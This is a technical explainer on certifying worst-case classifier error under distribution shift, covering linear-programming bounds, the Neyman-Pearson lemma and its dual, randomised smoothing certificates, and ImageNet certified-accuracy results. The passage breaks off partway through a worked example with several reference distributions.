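# Worst-case bounds on a classifier's error under distribution shift, computed from known expectations

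## The problem: bounding error under one distribution from measurements under another

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of several classes, and its error is the share of inputs it assigns wrongly. This share depends on the probability distribution of the inputs. Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution on which the classifier was measured, called the source distribution P, and the one on which it is used, called the target distribution Q. A worst-case bound is a number that the error under Q cannot exceed, given the measurements under P and a stated set of other facts about P, Q and the classifier.

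Shifts of this kind are common. *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury*, a systematic review from July 2025, compared how hospital models performed on their developers' data and on patients from elsewhere. The usual score, AUROC, measures how well a model ranks patients who will fall ill above those who will not (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). It often fell by nearly 0.05 to 0.1 on the outside patients. Only a third of the studies had made this comparison. In *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, Weber, Li and colleagues (2022) give the example of a self-driving system that was trained on data from the northern hemisphere and may fail in a desert.

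### Why a measurement under P implies nothing by itself

Suppose a classifier has an error of 10 per cent on test data from a distribution P. Without further information, its error under another distribution Q could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent.

One difficulty is that the target distribution Q may produce inputs that the source distribution P never does. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) identifies this problem in an earlier learning bound. That bound includes the average difference between the source's and target's labels, taken over the target's inputs. The source's labels are arbitrary on inputs it never produces, so this average can take any value and the bound fails.

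The correct answers may also change while the inputs stay the same, as when one set of symptoms points to different diseases in two countries. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that complete knowledge of the labelled source and of the target's unlabelled inputs is not enough to determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the target. That accuracy is determined only if an assumption about the shift, combined with this knowledge, leaves just one possibility for how labels depend on inputs under Q. In their example, two classes each have a bell-shaped distribution of inputs, and they are mixed in different proportions in the source and the target. The new mixture could result from covariate shift, where inputs change in frequency but each input keeps its label probabilities, or from label shift, where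 classes change in frequency but each class keeps its distribution of inputs. Both explanations fit the observed data perfectly, but they give different target errors for every classifier.

Bounding error under Q from measurements under P requires an assumption or extra knowledge that links the two distributions. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023) starts from the identity that target error equals source error plus a gap. This identity gives no useful bound unless the gap is also bounded. To bound it, the paper assumes that some member of a class of alternative classifiers has a gap at least as large as the true one.

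A link may give the analyst an estimate or a certificate. An estimate is a best guess. Garg and colleagues propose a method that estimates the target error from the classifier's confidence scores. It was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods in their experiments, but their impossibility result implies that it must go wrong on some shifts. A certificate is a bound that holds in every case consistent with the stated information. It can be far above the true error, but it can be below it only if the information is false.

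### The basic linear programme

Let φ(x) be the probability that the classifier gets input x wrong. The average of φ under P, written E_P[φ], is the error in the test, and its average under Q, written E_Q[φ], is the error in use. Any function with values between 0 and 1 whose average matters is a *test function*. An *expectation constraint* (also called a moment constraint) requires the average of a test function to equal a known value or lie within known limits. The measurement under P gives the constraint E_P[φ] = a.

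The simplest worst-case bound comes from an analyst who knows P, Q and a, and knows nothing else about φ. The analyst solves

maximise E_Q[φ] over all functions φ with 0 ≤ φ ≤ 1,

subject to E_P[φ] = a.

This is a linear programme, an optimisation in which the objective and the constraints are weighted sums of the unknowns. The unknowns are the values of φ, one for each input. Their weights are the probabilities under Q in the objective and under P in the constraint. The true φ is among the candidates, so the maximum of E_Q[φ] is at least the true value and is therefore a certificate.

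*Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) minimises the average of a correct response, which is equivalent to this programme after replacing φ by 1 − φ. The paper explains that considering only the actual classifier would give an exact answer, but finding the worst perturbation of a real neural network would be computationally prohibitive. It therefore searches over all functions with values between 0 and 1, a class that contains the actual classifier and is easy to optimise over.

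That exchange is a *relaxation*, which replaces a problem with an easier one that has a larger feasible set (the set of candidates that satisfy every constraint). Enlarging the set cannot lower the maximum, so the result is still a valid upper bound, though it may be looser. A bound is *tight* when some function or distribution consistent with the known information attains it. A tight bound may still be well above the error of the classifier under study, and lowering it requires more information.

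The *likelihood ratio* at an input is its density under Q divided by its density under P (for discrete outcomes, one probability divided by the other). It is above 1 where the shift makes an input more common, and infinite where Q produces an input that P never does. An analyst who still has each test result separately, knows the likelihood ratio and can assume covariate shift does not need a worst-case bound, because weighting each result by its ratio recovers the target error, as Garg and colleagues note. The linear programme is for an analyst who has kept only the average, and so does not know whether the errors fell on inputs that are rarer or more common under Q.

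The *dual problem* is a companion to the linear programme with one variable, a *multiplier*, for each constraint. Take any number λ. Since E_P[φ] = a, subtracting λE_P[φ] from the target error and adding λa changes nothing:

E_Q[φ] = λa + (E_Q[φ] − λE_P[φ]).

Replacing the bracket by its largest value over all functions φ between 0 and 1, whether or not they satisfy the constraint, cannot decrease the right-hand side. The result is therefore an upper bound on the target error for every choice of λ. Without the constraint, the value of φ at one input does not restrict its value at another, so the maximisation can be done separately at each input. The dual problem is to find the λ that gives the lowest bound. A poorly chosen λ makes the bound looser, but the bound still holds.

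The programme assumes that φ is the same function under P and Q. If an outcome is an input with its correct label, this holds automatically, because φ is 1 when the classifier's answer differs from the label and 0 otherwise, but Q must then be a distribution over both inputs and labels. If an outcome is an input alone, φ also depends on how often each label occurs with that input, so using the same φ for both distributions amounts to assuming covariate shift.

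### A four-outcome example

A small example with four outcomes is enough to compare bounds. The outcomes can represent four kinds of input, ranging from common to rare in testing. In deployment, their frequencies are reversed.

| Outcome | P | Q | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 4 |

The error under P is 0.10. Writing φ₁ to φ₄ for the error probabilities on the four outcomes, the basic programme is to maximise

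0.1φ₁ + 0.2φ₂ + 0.3φ₃ + 0.4φ₄

subject to 0.4φ₁ + 0.3φ₂ + 0.2φ₃ + 0.1φ₄ = 0.10, with each φ between 0 and 1.

Many classifiers fit the measured error of 0.10 under P, including the following three, none of which is the extreme case. One that errs a tenth of the time on every outcome also has an error of 0.10 under Q. One that errs only on a third of the inputs of kind 2 has an error of about 0.067 under Q. One that errs only on half the inputs of kind 3 has an error of 0.15 under Q.

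In practice, the analyst's knowledge seldom matches this case exactly. The problem takes three forms, in which the test function, the target distribution or both are partly unknown.

### Both distributions known, test function unknown: randomised smoothing

An analyst can know P and Q exactly without knowing the classifier if the analyst constructs both distributions, as in *randomised smoothing*, the main application of the basic programme. Smoothing replaces a classifier by its average output under random noise added to the input. The method in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) adds independent Gaussian noise to each pixel of an image, records the class that the original classifier gives, repeats this many times, and returns the most frequent class.

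Smoothing is meant to protect against adversarial perturbations, which are changes to an image too small for a person to notice that make a neural network misclassify it. Suppose an adversary moves the clean image x to x + δ. Then P is the noise distribution centred on x, and Q is the same distribution centred on x + δ. Both have explicit formulas. The test function φ is 1 on a noisy image that the original classifier puts in some class other than the smoothed classifier's answer at x, and 0 otherwise. Running the original classifier on noisy copies of x gives an estimate of φ's average under P. If the worst-case average under Q is below one half, the smoothed classifier's answer at x still has a majority at x + δ, so the prediction doesn't change. The *certified radius* is the largest size of perturbation for which this guarantee holds. Because "error" here means disagreement with the prediction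 on the clean image, a smoothed classifier that is wrong on x may be certified to give the same wrong answer everywhere within that radius.

The noise links the two distributions. Without it, P and Q would be single points with no input in common, and the classifier's output at x would give no information about its output at x + δ. With Gaussian noise, the two distributions overlap everywhere, and they overlap heavily when δ is short compared with the spread of the noise. The guarantee needs no property of the network. *A Framework for Robustness Certification of Smoothed Classifiers Using F-Divergences*, in which Dvijotham and colleagues generalised the method in 2020, stresses that the analyst needs only black-box access, submitting inputs and seeing outputs. This is also why the method scaled. Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019 that exact methods, which decide whether any harmful perturbation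 exists for a given network, had not scaled beyond about 100,000 activations.

Earlier guarantees for smoothing were loose. Lecuyer and colleagues derived one from inequalities in differential privacy (a theory of how little a random output reveals about any one record), and Li and colleagues derived a stronger one from information theory. Cohen and colleagues gave the first tight guarantee for Gaussian noise, meaning that nobody can certify a larger radius from the class probabilities at x alone. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, one of their smoothed classifiers was correct on 67 per cent of the images. It was provably correct on 49 per cent under every perturbation of Euclidean length below 0.5, which is about the length of a change to one colour value of one pixel by half its range. *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee,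 Yuan and colleagues, 2019) also treats discrete noise, for which the programme has the form of the four-outcome example.

The value of a is never known exactly, because it is estimated from a finite number of runs. *LipNeXt* (2026), which pursues a rival method with deterministic guarantees, says smoothing takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs per image, and objects that there is always a small chance of a false certificate, typically below 0.1 per cent.

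A subtler failure comes from violating the requirement that φ stay fixed. In *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) consider systems that discard some noisy inputs, such as those on which the classifier is unsure, and count votes among the rest. If a system discards 90% of the inputs and one class wins 90% of the remaining votes, the reported share is 0.9, but the probability that a noisy input is both kept and assigned to that class is only 0.09. The programme applies to 0.09, which is the average of a fixed function, but not to 0.9, which is a ratio whose denominator changes as the centre of the noise moves. In their one-dimensional counterexample, putting the ratio into the standard formula certifies a radius of about 0.19 around a point that lies 0.1 from a change of label. They also found verified label changes inside such radii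 for a confidence filter that other researchers had released.

The perturbed object can also be a model or a training set rather than an image. *CRFL* (2021) adds noise to the parameters of a model that many parties train jointly, and mentions Dvijotham and colleagues' name for the general task, "information-limited robust certification". Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, smooth the whole training set along with the test input by drawing random subsamples of the examples and adding noise to them. P then comes from the clean data and Q from data that an attacker has corrupted. Both distributions are known in principle, but each is a mixture with one component for every possible subsample (n^k of them when the procedure draws k times with replacement from n examples), so computing the likelihood ratio directly is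 generally infeasible. Rose and Oprea therefore relax the problem by replacing the set of possible Qs with a larger convex set that limits only how far Q may diverge from P.

The analyst may also measure more than one average of φ. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues do this in *Higher-Order Certification* to enlarge the certified region without changing the noise, because the region the usual certificate covers can be arbitrarily small compared with the best possible one.

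### Test function known, target seen only through averages

A hospital that considers buying a diagnostic model may be in the opposite position. The developer can say how often the model errs on each kind of patient, so φ is known. The hospital's patients are not available as individual records, for reasons of privacy, but the hospital has published their average age and the share with diabetes. The unknown is now Q, and the programme becomes

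maximise E_Q[φ] over all probability distributions Q,

subject to E_Q[g] = m for each published statistic,

where g is the quantity averaged (age, say) and m its published value. This too is a linear programme, since for a fixed φ the target error is a weighted sum of the unknown probabilities. In the four-outcome example, the analyst would have all four values of φ but would lose the column for Q, and might know only that the average outcome number is 3.0 there, against 2.0 under P.

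Mathematicians call this the moment problem, and it is much older than machine learning. *Robust Conditional Probabilities* (2017) cites Chebyshev's inequality as an early case. The inequality uses only the mean and variance of a distribution to bound the probability of landing far from the mean, and it does not involve P. The developer needs data from P only to learn φ, and can learn it only for kinds of patient that P contains.

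El-Hay and Yanover (2022) work with the same information in medicine but compute an estimate. Their algorithm reweights the patients in the developer's sample until the weighted averages match the outside hospital's statistics, then computes the performance under those weights. El-Hay, Reps and Yanover (2025), in *Extensive benchmarking of a method that estimates external model performance*, tested it on five US data sources. Many sets of weights can match the same few averages and can give different errors, so a certificate has to use the largest error that any of them gives.

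### Target known only to lie near the source

Often the analyst has neither the full φ nor any statistic of Q, because the future data do not exist yet. The analyst knows only a large network's average loss on data from P, and perhaps the variance, and must assume that Q will not be far from P. Weber and colleagues define the worst-case risk as the largest average loss over an *uncertainty set* of distributions around P. They certify that, for every Q within distance ρ of P, the average loss is at most a number computed from ρ and measurements under P. They use the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the two densities, and summarise the loss by its mean and variance. Their method requires an upper limit on the loss but no smoothness, so they could bound the error rate of full-size ImageNet networks. The earlier methods in their comparison had been applied to nothing larger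 than MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits.

In the four-outcome example, this analyst knows the column for P, the error of 0.10, and an upper bound ρ on the distance between the columns for P and Q. The target error is the sum, over outcomes, of each outcome's probability under Q times the error on that outcome. Both factors are unknown, so the joint problem is no longer a linear programme. It also depends on ρ, which no test under P can determine. The analyst must judge how far the distribution will shift, and the certificate holds only if the actual shift is no larger than ρ.

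## The exact bound from one expectation: the Neyman-Pearson solution

An analyst who knows P, Q and the error a under P can solve the basic programme exactly. The solution takes a minute by hand when there are only four outcomes. For Gaussian noise, it reduces to a one-line formula that researchers still use to certify smoothed classifiers.

### Solving the programme by sorting

The value a limits the classifier's total error under P. Erring on every input in one outcome adds that outcome's probability under P to this total and its probability under Q to the target error. The likelihood ratio is therefore the target error gained per unit of error under P. The target error is largest when the classifier errs on all of the outcome with the highest likelihood ratio, then on the outcome with the next highest, and so on until the total error under P reaches a.

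In the four-outcome example, outcome 4 has the highest ratio. With a = 0.10, making errors on every input of kind 4 uses the whole budget, since these inputs have probability 0.1 under P. They have probability 0.4 under Q, so the bound is 0.40. With a = 0.20, outcome 4 uses half the budget, and the remaining 0.1 goes to outcome 3. Outcome 3 has probability 0.2 under P and 0.3 under Q, so the remaining budget covers half of it and adds 0.15 to the error under Q. The bound is 0.40 + 0.15 = 0.55.

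Filling the outcomes in the opposite order, from the lowest ratio upwards, gives the smallest target error that fits the measurement.

| Error under P | Worst-case φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, φ₄ | Largest error under Q | Smallest error under Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.40 | 0.025 |
| 0.20 | 0, 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 0.30 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.70 | 0.075 |
| 0.60 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.90 | 0.233 |

A measured error of 0.10 thus confines the target error to between 0.025 and 0.40. The upper bound rises more slowly as the source error grows. The first 0.10 of source error can add 0.40 to the target error, but the next 0.20 can add only 0.30 because it must fall on an outcome with a lower ratio.

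Inputs that occur under Q but never under P come first in the order and add nothing to the expectation under P, so the bound always includes their whole probability under Q. If 30 per cent of the target's inputs never occur in the source, the bound is at least 0.30, whatever is measured under P.

### The Neyman-Pearson lemma

Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that no other allocation does better, while working on a different problem. A statistician receives one observation, drawn from either P or Q, and has to decide which. A test is a function φ that gives, for each possible observation, the probability of answering "Q". Its average under P is the false-alarm rate, and its average under Q is the detection rate. Neyman and Pearson looked for the test with the highest detection rate among those with a false-alarm rate of at most a. This is the same optimisation problem as the basic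 programme, with φ in place of the classifier's error at each observation, so the best test for telling Q from P also gives the errors of the classifier that does worst when moved from P to Q.

Let p(x) and q(x) be the densities of P and Q at x (or probabilities, for discrete outcomes). For a threshold λ ≥ 0, let φ* be a function that equals 1 where q(x) > λp(x), equals 0 where q(x) < λp(x), and takes any values between 0 and 1 where q(x) = λp(x). If E_P[φ*] = a, then by the Neyman-Pearson lemma, no function φ with values between 0 and 1 and E_P[φ] ≤ a has a larger average under Q than φ* has.

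The proof rests on one inequality, which holds at every x:

(φ*(x) − φ(x)) · (q(x) − λp(x)) ≥ 0.

Where q(x) > λp(x), φ* is 1 and φ cannot exceed it, so neither factor is negative. Where q(x) < λp(x), φ* is 0 and φ cannot be below it, so neither factor is positive. Where the two sides are equal, the product is zero. Adding up over all x gives

E_Q[φ*] − E_Q[φ] ≥ λ(E_P[φ*] − E_P[φ]) ≥ 0,

where the last step holds because λ ≥ 0 and E_P[φ] is at most a. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) uses this short argument. Cohen and colleagues prove the same result at greater length for functions that output 0 or 1, possibly at random.

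*Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates* (2022) assumes that the set of inputs sharing any given likelihood ratio has probability zero. This is true of Gaussian noise, and the worst-case function then takes only the values 0 and 1. The assumption fails for discrete outcomes, so the function may need a fractional value at the threshold. At a = 0.20 in the example, the threshold is 1.5, which is the ratio of outcome 3, and the solution needs φ₃ = 0.5. If only the values 0 and 1 were allowed, a classifier could have an error of 0.20 under P only by erring on all of outcome 3 and nothing else, and the bound would drop to 0.30. That bound would be valid only for a classifier that treats all inputs within an outcome alike. Each outcome in the example stands for many different inputs, so a classifier can err on half of them, and the correct bound is 0.55.

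### The dual: a price on source error

The dual problem gives the same number from the other side. As shown earlier, for any λ the target error is at most λa plus the largest value of E_Q[φ] − λE_P[φ] over all functions φ between 0 and 1. That largest value is easy to find. At each x, φ multiplies q(x) − λp(x), so the maximum has φ = 1 where this difference is positive and φ = 0 elsewhere. The bound is therefore

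B(λ) = λa + ∫ (q(x) − λp(x))₊ dx,

where (t)₊ means t if t is positive and 0 otherwise, and a sum replaces the integral if the outcomes are discrete. The integral is the *hockey-stick divergence* between Q and P. The dual problem is to minimise B(λ) over λ ≥ 0. Negative values of λ are useless, since they give bounds of 1 or more.

With a = 0.10 and λ = 2, the differences q − 2p for the four outcomes are −0.7, −0.4, −0.1 and 0.2. Only the last is positive, so B(2) = 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.40. Other values of λ give these bounds:

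| λ | λa | Hockey-stick divergence | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

Sorting produced a function with a target error of 0.40, and the multiplier λ = 2 proves that no function has a higher target error. The function and the multiplier are enough to check this answer without solving the optimization problem again.

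The row for λ = 1 gives a familiar bound, the source error plus the *total variation* distance between P and Q. This distance is the largest difference between any event's probabilities under P and Q, and it equals the hockey-stick divergence at λ = 1. The bound holds for every P and Q, but here it is 0.50, and a better choice of λ lowers it by a fifth.

The multiplier λ is the rate at which the bound grows as the measured error increases. At a = 0.10, the budget runs out exactly when outcome 4 is full. The bound grows with the budget at a rate of 4 just below this point and 1.5 just above it, so every λ between 1.5 and 4 gives the optimum. At a = 0.20, the budget runs out in the middle of outcome 3, and only λ = 1.5 gives the optimum of 0.55.

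The two problems always have the same value in this setting. If λ is the threshold in the Neyman-Pearson lemma, φ* is 1 wherever q(x) − λp(x) is positive and 0 wherever it is negative, so the hockey-stick divergence equals E_Q[φ*] − λa, and adding λa gives E_Q[φ*].

### A set of possible targets

The analyst does not know which perturbation δ an adversary has applied to an image, and so has to consider a set of possible distributions Q, one for each δ. Zhang and colleagues call the resulting problem *constrained adversarial certification*. Let p, written without an argument, be the share of noisy copies of the clean image x on which the original classifier gives the smoothed classifier's answer. In the terms used so far, p = 1 − a. The problem is to find the smallest share that a function f in a class F can have at x + δ, over all allowed perturbations δ, given that its share at x is p.

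Their Theorem 1 begins with a dual bound. For every λ ≥ 0, the share at each allowed x + δ is at least

λp − max over δ of D(λP, Q_δ),

where Q_δ is the noise centred on x + δ, and the discrepancy D is the largest value of λE_P[f] − E_{Q_δ}[f] over all f in F. This is *weak duality*, which holds for any class F that contains the real classifier. When F consists of all functions with values between 0 and 1, the theorem gives D in closed form, as the integral of (λp(x) − q_δ(x))₊. The result is the bound B(λ) again, seen from the side of correct answers. In the four-outcome example with p = 0.9 and λ = 2, the discrepancy is 0.7 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 1.2, and 1.8 − 1.2 = 0.6, which is one minus the error bound of 0.40.

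This dual bound is exact for a single Q but may not be for a set of them. The best λ may differ from one δ to another, but the dual uses a single λ for every δ, which can lower the guarantee. The theorem's condition for *strong duality*, meaning that the dual bound equals the exact one, is that the same perturbation is the worst for every λ. Zhang and colleagues prove that their cases satisfy it. For Gaussian noise and perturbations of Euclidean length at most r, symmetry makes all directions equivalent, and any perturbation of length exactly r is the worst, so only a one-dimensional search over λ remains.

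### The Gaussian certificate

Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and the perturbation δ has length r. Dividing the density of Q, centred on x + δ, by that of P, centred on x, gives

q(z)/p(z) = exp( δ·(z − x)/σ² − r²/(2σ²) ).

The product δ·(z − x) measures how far the noisy image z lies from x in the direction of δ, and the likelihood ratio depends on z only through this product. Sorting by likelihood ratio therefore sorts images by position along a single line, even if each image has 150,000 colour values. The worst-case classifier gives the right answer on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ and a wrong answer on the other. *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (2023) intuitively describes the least robust model as one that gives the right class on noisy inputs that are likely around the clean image and unlikely around the perturbed one.

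Let t = δ·(z − x)/(rσ), the position along the line in units of σ. Then t has a standard normal distribution under P, and the same distribution shifted up by r/σ under Q. Φ(c) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most c, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ.

The worst-case classifier is right where t ≤ c, for some cut-off c. To match the measured share it needs Φ(c) = p, so c = Φ⁻¹(p). Under Q, the probability that t ≤ c is Φ(c − r/σ). The smallest possible share of right answers at the perturbed image is therefore

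Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ ).

The prediction cannot change while this is above one half, which means while Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ is positive. The certified radius is

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Suppose the original classifier gives the same class on 90 per cent of the noisy copies. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, so after a perturbation of length r = 0.5σ, the share of noisy copies given that class is at least Φ(0.78), or 0.783. The certified radius is 1.28σ, which is 0.64 for noise with σ = 0.5.

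The formula does not include the number of pixels, so a fixed radius might mean less for a larger image. Cohen and colleagues answer that larger images can tolerate more noise before their content becomes unrecognisable, so σ can grow with the resolution. But a larger σ helps only while p stays high, and p falls as the noise grows.

With more than two classes the analyst can also use the share p′ of the runner-up class. Cohen and colleagues apply the lemma twice, once to find how far the top class can fall and once to find how far the runner-up can rise, and obtain

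R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(p′)).

If p = 0.9 and no other class has more than 0.01, the radius grows from 1.28σ to about 1.80σ. A class can get a certificate without a majority. For example, shares of 0.4 for the top class and 0.2 for the runner-up give a radius of about 0.29σ. The paper's procedure sets p′ = 1 − p, which gives the simpler formula.

### The Laplace certificate, and other shapes of noise

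Laplace noise suits a different measure of perturbation size, the ℓ₁ length, which is the sum of the absolute changes to all the values. The noise density at z is proportional to exp(−‖z‖₁/b), where ‖·‖₁ denotes ℓ₁ length and b sets the scale. The worst perturbation of ℓ₁ length r puts the whole change into one value. Along that coordinate, the likelihood ratio rises up to the shifted centre and then stays constant at e^(r/b). The target error is therefore at most e^(r/b) times the source error. Under Gaussian noise, the likelihood ratio is unbounded.

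Errors placed entirely in the region beyond the shifted centre multiply by this maximum factor. The region has probability ½e^(−r/b) under P. If the error 1 − p fits inside it, the smallest share of right answers at the perturbed input is

1 − e^(r/b)(1 − p).

If the error is too large to fit but is still at most one half, the smallest share is e^(−r/b)/(4(1 − p)). The two expressions meet where the share equals one half, so the first alone settles the certified radius:

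R = −b ln(2(1 − p)).

For p = 0.9 and r = 0.5b, the share is at least 0.835, and the radius is 1.61b. Teng, Lee and Yuan had derived this radius earlier using hypothesis testing. Zhang and colleagues recover it and the Gaussian radius as corollaries of their theorem.

Their dual form can also be used to compare noise distributions. The bound improves when the noise stays close to the image, because the classifier is then right more often and λp is larger. It also improves when the original and shifted noise overlap heavily, because the discrepancy term is then smaller. In high dimensions, Gaussian noise does not stay close to the image. Nearly all of it lies in a thin shell about σ√d away, where d is the number of values in the image. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and σ = 0.5, this distance is about 194. Zhang and colleagues therefore multiplied the Gaussian density by a negative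 power of the noise's length, which moves probability towards the centre. The new noise has no closed formula, so they estimated the discrepancy by sampling.

The gain on ImageNet was small, one or two percentage points of certified accuracy. They had no success on that dataset against perturbations that may change every colour value by a small amount. With this noise or with Gaussian noise, certifying a change of up to r in every value is as hard as certifying a perturbation of Euclidean length r√d. Changing each value of a 224 by 224 image by one step out of 255 gives a length of about 1.5.

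If the likelihood ratio is too complicated to compute, an analyst can instead use an f-divergence, which summarises the difference between P and Q in one number but gives a looser bound.

### Certified accuracy on ImageNet since 2019

Cohen and colleagues tested the Gaussian formula on 500 ImageNet images. They trained a standard 50-layer network on images with added noise, because an ordinary network performs badly on heavily noisy images. For each test image, they drew 100 noisy copies to guess the top class and 100,000 more to estimate p, then put a lower confidence limit for p into the formula. This took 110 seconds per image. The *certified accuracy* at a given radius is the share of images that the smoothed classifier gets right with a certified radius at least that large.

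Certified accuracy fell from 49 per cent at radius 0.5 to 12 per cent at radius 3.0. The noise level that was best for large radii, σ = 1.00, reduced ordinary accuracy to 44 per cent, compared with 67 per cent at σ = 0.25. Large radii are hard to certify because the formula requires the network to give the same class on nearly all the noisy copies. With σ = 0.5, a radius of 1.0 requires p to be at least Φ(2), or 97.7 per cent, and a radius of 2.0 requires more than 99.99 per cent.

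Later work has improved the results mainly by raising p. In 2022 Carlini and colleagues placed a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images, in front of an ordinary classifier. The certificate needed no change, because the analyst can treat the denoiser and classifier together as a single black box. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, observed that the denoiser misestimates the noise, so the classifier receives images unlike those it was trained on. They searched for the noise that harmed the classifier most after denoising and trained the classifier on the resulting images.

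| Certified radius | Gaussian noise, 2019 | Reshaped noise, 2020 | Denoiser with fine-tuned classifier | Denoiser with classifier trained on the worst noise, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 50% | 68% | 74% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 39% | 59% | 64% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 21% | 39% | 40% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 13% | 22% | 29% |

The two right-hand columns come from the comparison by Hedayatnia and colleagues, who certified only 100 ImageNet images, using 10,000 noisy copies of each. Each image counts for one percentage point, so the difference between 39 and 40 is meaningless and the difference between 59 and 64 means little. The rise since 2019 is too large to be sampling error.

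Their ImageNet comparison covers only the methods of Carlini and colleagues, so it does not show which method is best today. In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025), Lei, Berner and colleagues trained a single network to denoise and classify in one step. They report certified accuracy 5.3 per cent higher on average than diffusion-based methods, and up to 11.6 per cent higher at large radii, with 85 times less computation.

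The main practical complaint is still the computing time. *RRISE* (2026) still computes radii as σΦ⁻¹(p), and reports that certifying 50,000 ImageNet images at the original sample size takes more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. To reduce this time, it uses a second network that predicts the class shares directly. *LipNeXt* avoids sampling by building a network whose output provably cannot change faster than its input. Its largest version, with two billion parameters, reached a certified accuracy of 22.4 per cent at radius 1.0, well above earlier networks of its kind but below what smoothing achieved at the same radius in 2019.

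### Tight over all functions, loose for the actual classifier

The Gaussian radius R is tight. Cohen and colleagues prove this by constructing, for any perturbation δ longer than R, a classifier that has exactly the measured class shares at x but whose smoothed prediction changes at x + δ. Its boundary is flat and perpendicular to δ.

For a two-class classifier with a flat decision boundary, smoothing leaves the predictions unchanged, and Cohen and colleagues show that the radius R exactly equals the distance from x to the boundary.

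Most classifiers are not like this, and even a small change can make the guarantee lower than the true accuracy. Suppose the inputs are single numbers, and the classifier is right within 1.645σ of x and wrong beyond that on both sides. It is right on 90 per cent of noisy copies, so its certified radius is 1.28σ, as before. But half its errors lie on the side that the perturbation moves away from. At a perturbation of 0.5σ it is right 85.8 per cent of the time, against a guarantee of 78.3, and its prediction holds up to about 1.64σ. The guarantee is lower because it uses only the measured share of 0.9, which is the same whether the errors are on one side or both.

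The four-outcome example has the same weakness. The bound of 0.40 is the target error of a classifier that fails on every input of kind 4 and no others. A classifier that has the same source error but errs equally often on all four kinds has a target error of only 0.10.

Cohen and colleagues tested how large the gap is in a real network by attacking their smoothed ImageNet classifier beyond its certified radius R. They found a perturbation that changed the prediction within 1.5R for 17 per cent of the images they attacked, and within 2R for 53 per cent, so the certified radius was within a factor of two of the true radius for about half the images. The attack failed on the rest, but this does not prove that no such perturbation exists, so their true radii could be anywhere above R.

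## Adding expectations: several reference distributions and gradients

A second average, measured under a different distribution, can lower the bound because it rules out some of the arrangements of errors that fit the first.

In the four-outcome example, suppose the analyst also tests the classifier on equal numbers of all four kinds of input and finds an error of 0.15. This uniform distribution, U, gives each outcome a probability of 0.25. Doubling these probabilities and subtracting those of P leaves 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, which are the probabilities under Q. The averages of φ combine in the same way:

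E_Q[φ] = 2E_U[φ] − E_P[φ] = 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20.

The target error could be anywhere from 0.025 to 0.40 if the analyst knows only the source error. Adding the second measurement shows that it is exactly 0.20, although the analyst still does not know the error on any single kind of input.

The upper bound on the target error would have stayed at 0.40 if the uniform test had given an error of 0.25. The worst classifier consistent with the result under P alone errs on every input of kind 4 and no others, so its error under U is 0.25 and that test result would not have ruled it out. An extra expectation lowers the bound only when it rules out every function that attained the old bound.

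### The generalised Neyman-Pearson lemma

Suppose the analyst knows the averages a₁, …, aₙ of φ under n reference distributions, usually including the source, with densities q₁, …, qₙ. The problem is now to maximise E_Q[φ] over functions between 0 and 1 that match all n averages. Sorting outcomes by likelihood ratio no longer solves it, because an error on one outcome can contribute to several averages at once. The solution is to give each average's constraint its own Lagrange multiplier.

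For multipliers λ₁, …, λₙ, let φ* equal 1 where q(x) is greater than the weighted sum λ₁q₁(x) + … + λₙqₙ(x), 0 where it is smaller, and any values between 0 and 1 where the two are equal. If φ* has the known average under every reference, no other function with those averages has a larger average under Q. For the smallest target error, φ* instead equals 1 where q(x) is below the weighted sum and 0 where it is above.

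George Dantzig and Abraham Wald studied this generalised Neyman-Pearson lemma in 1951, and Herman Chernoff and Henry Scheffé extended it in 1952. The proof is the earlier one with a longer sum. At every x,

(φ*(x) − φ(x)) · (q(x) − λ₁q₁(x) − … − λₙqₙ(x)) ≥ 0.

When we sum over all x, the multiplier terms cancel because φ* and φ have the same average under each reference distribution. This leaves E_Q[φ*] ≥ E_Q[φ].

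The dual bound also keeps its form. For any multipliers, the target error is at most

λ₁a₁ + … + λₙaₙ + ∫ (q(x) − λ₁q₁(x) − … − λₙqₙ(x))₊ dx.

Suppose that, instead of the uniform test, the analyst runs a test R on equal numbers of kinds 3 and 4 only, and finds an error of 0.30. The best multipliers are then 2/3 for P and 2/3 for R:

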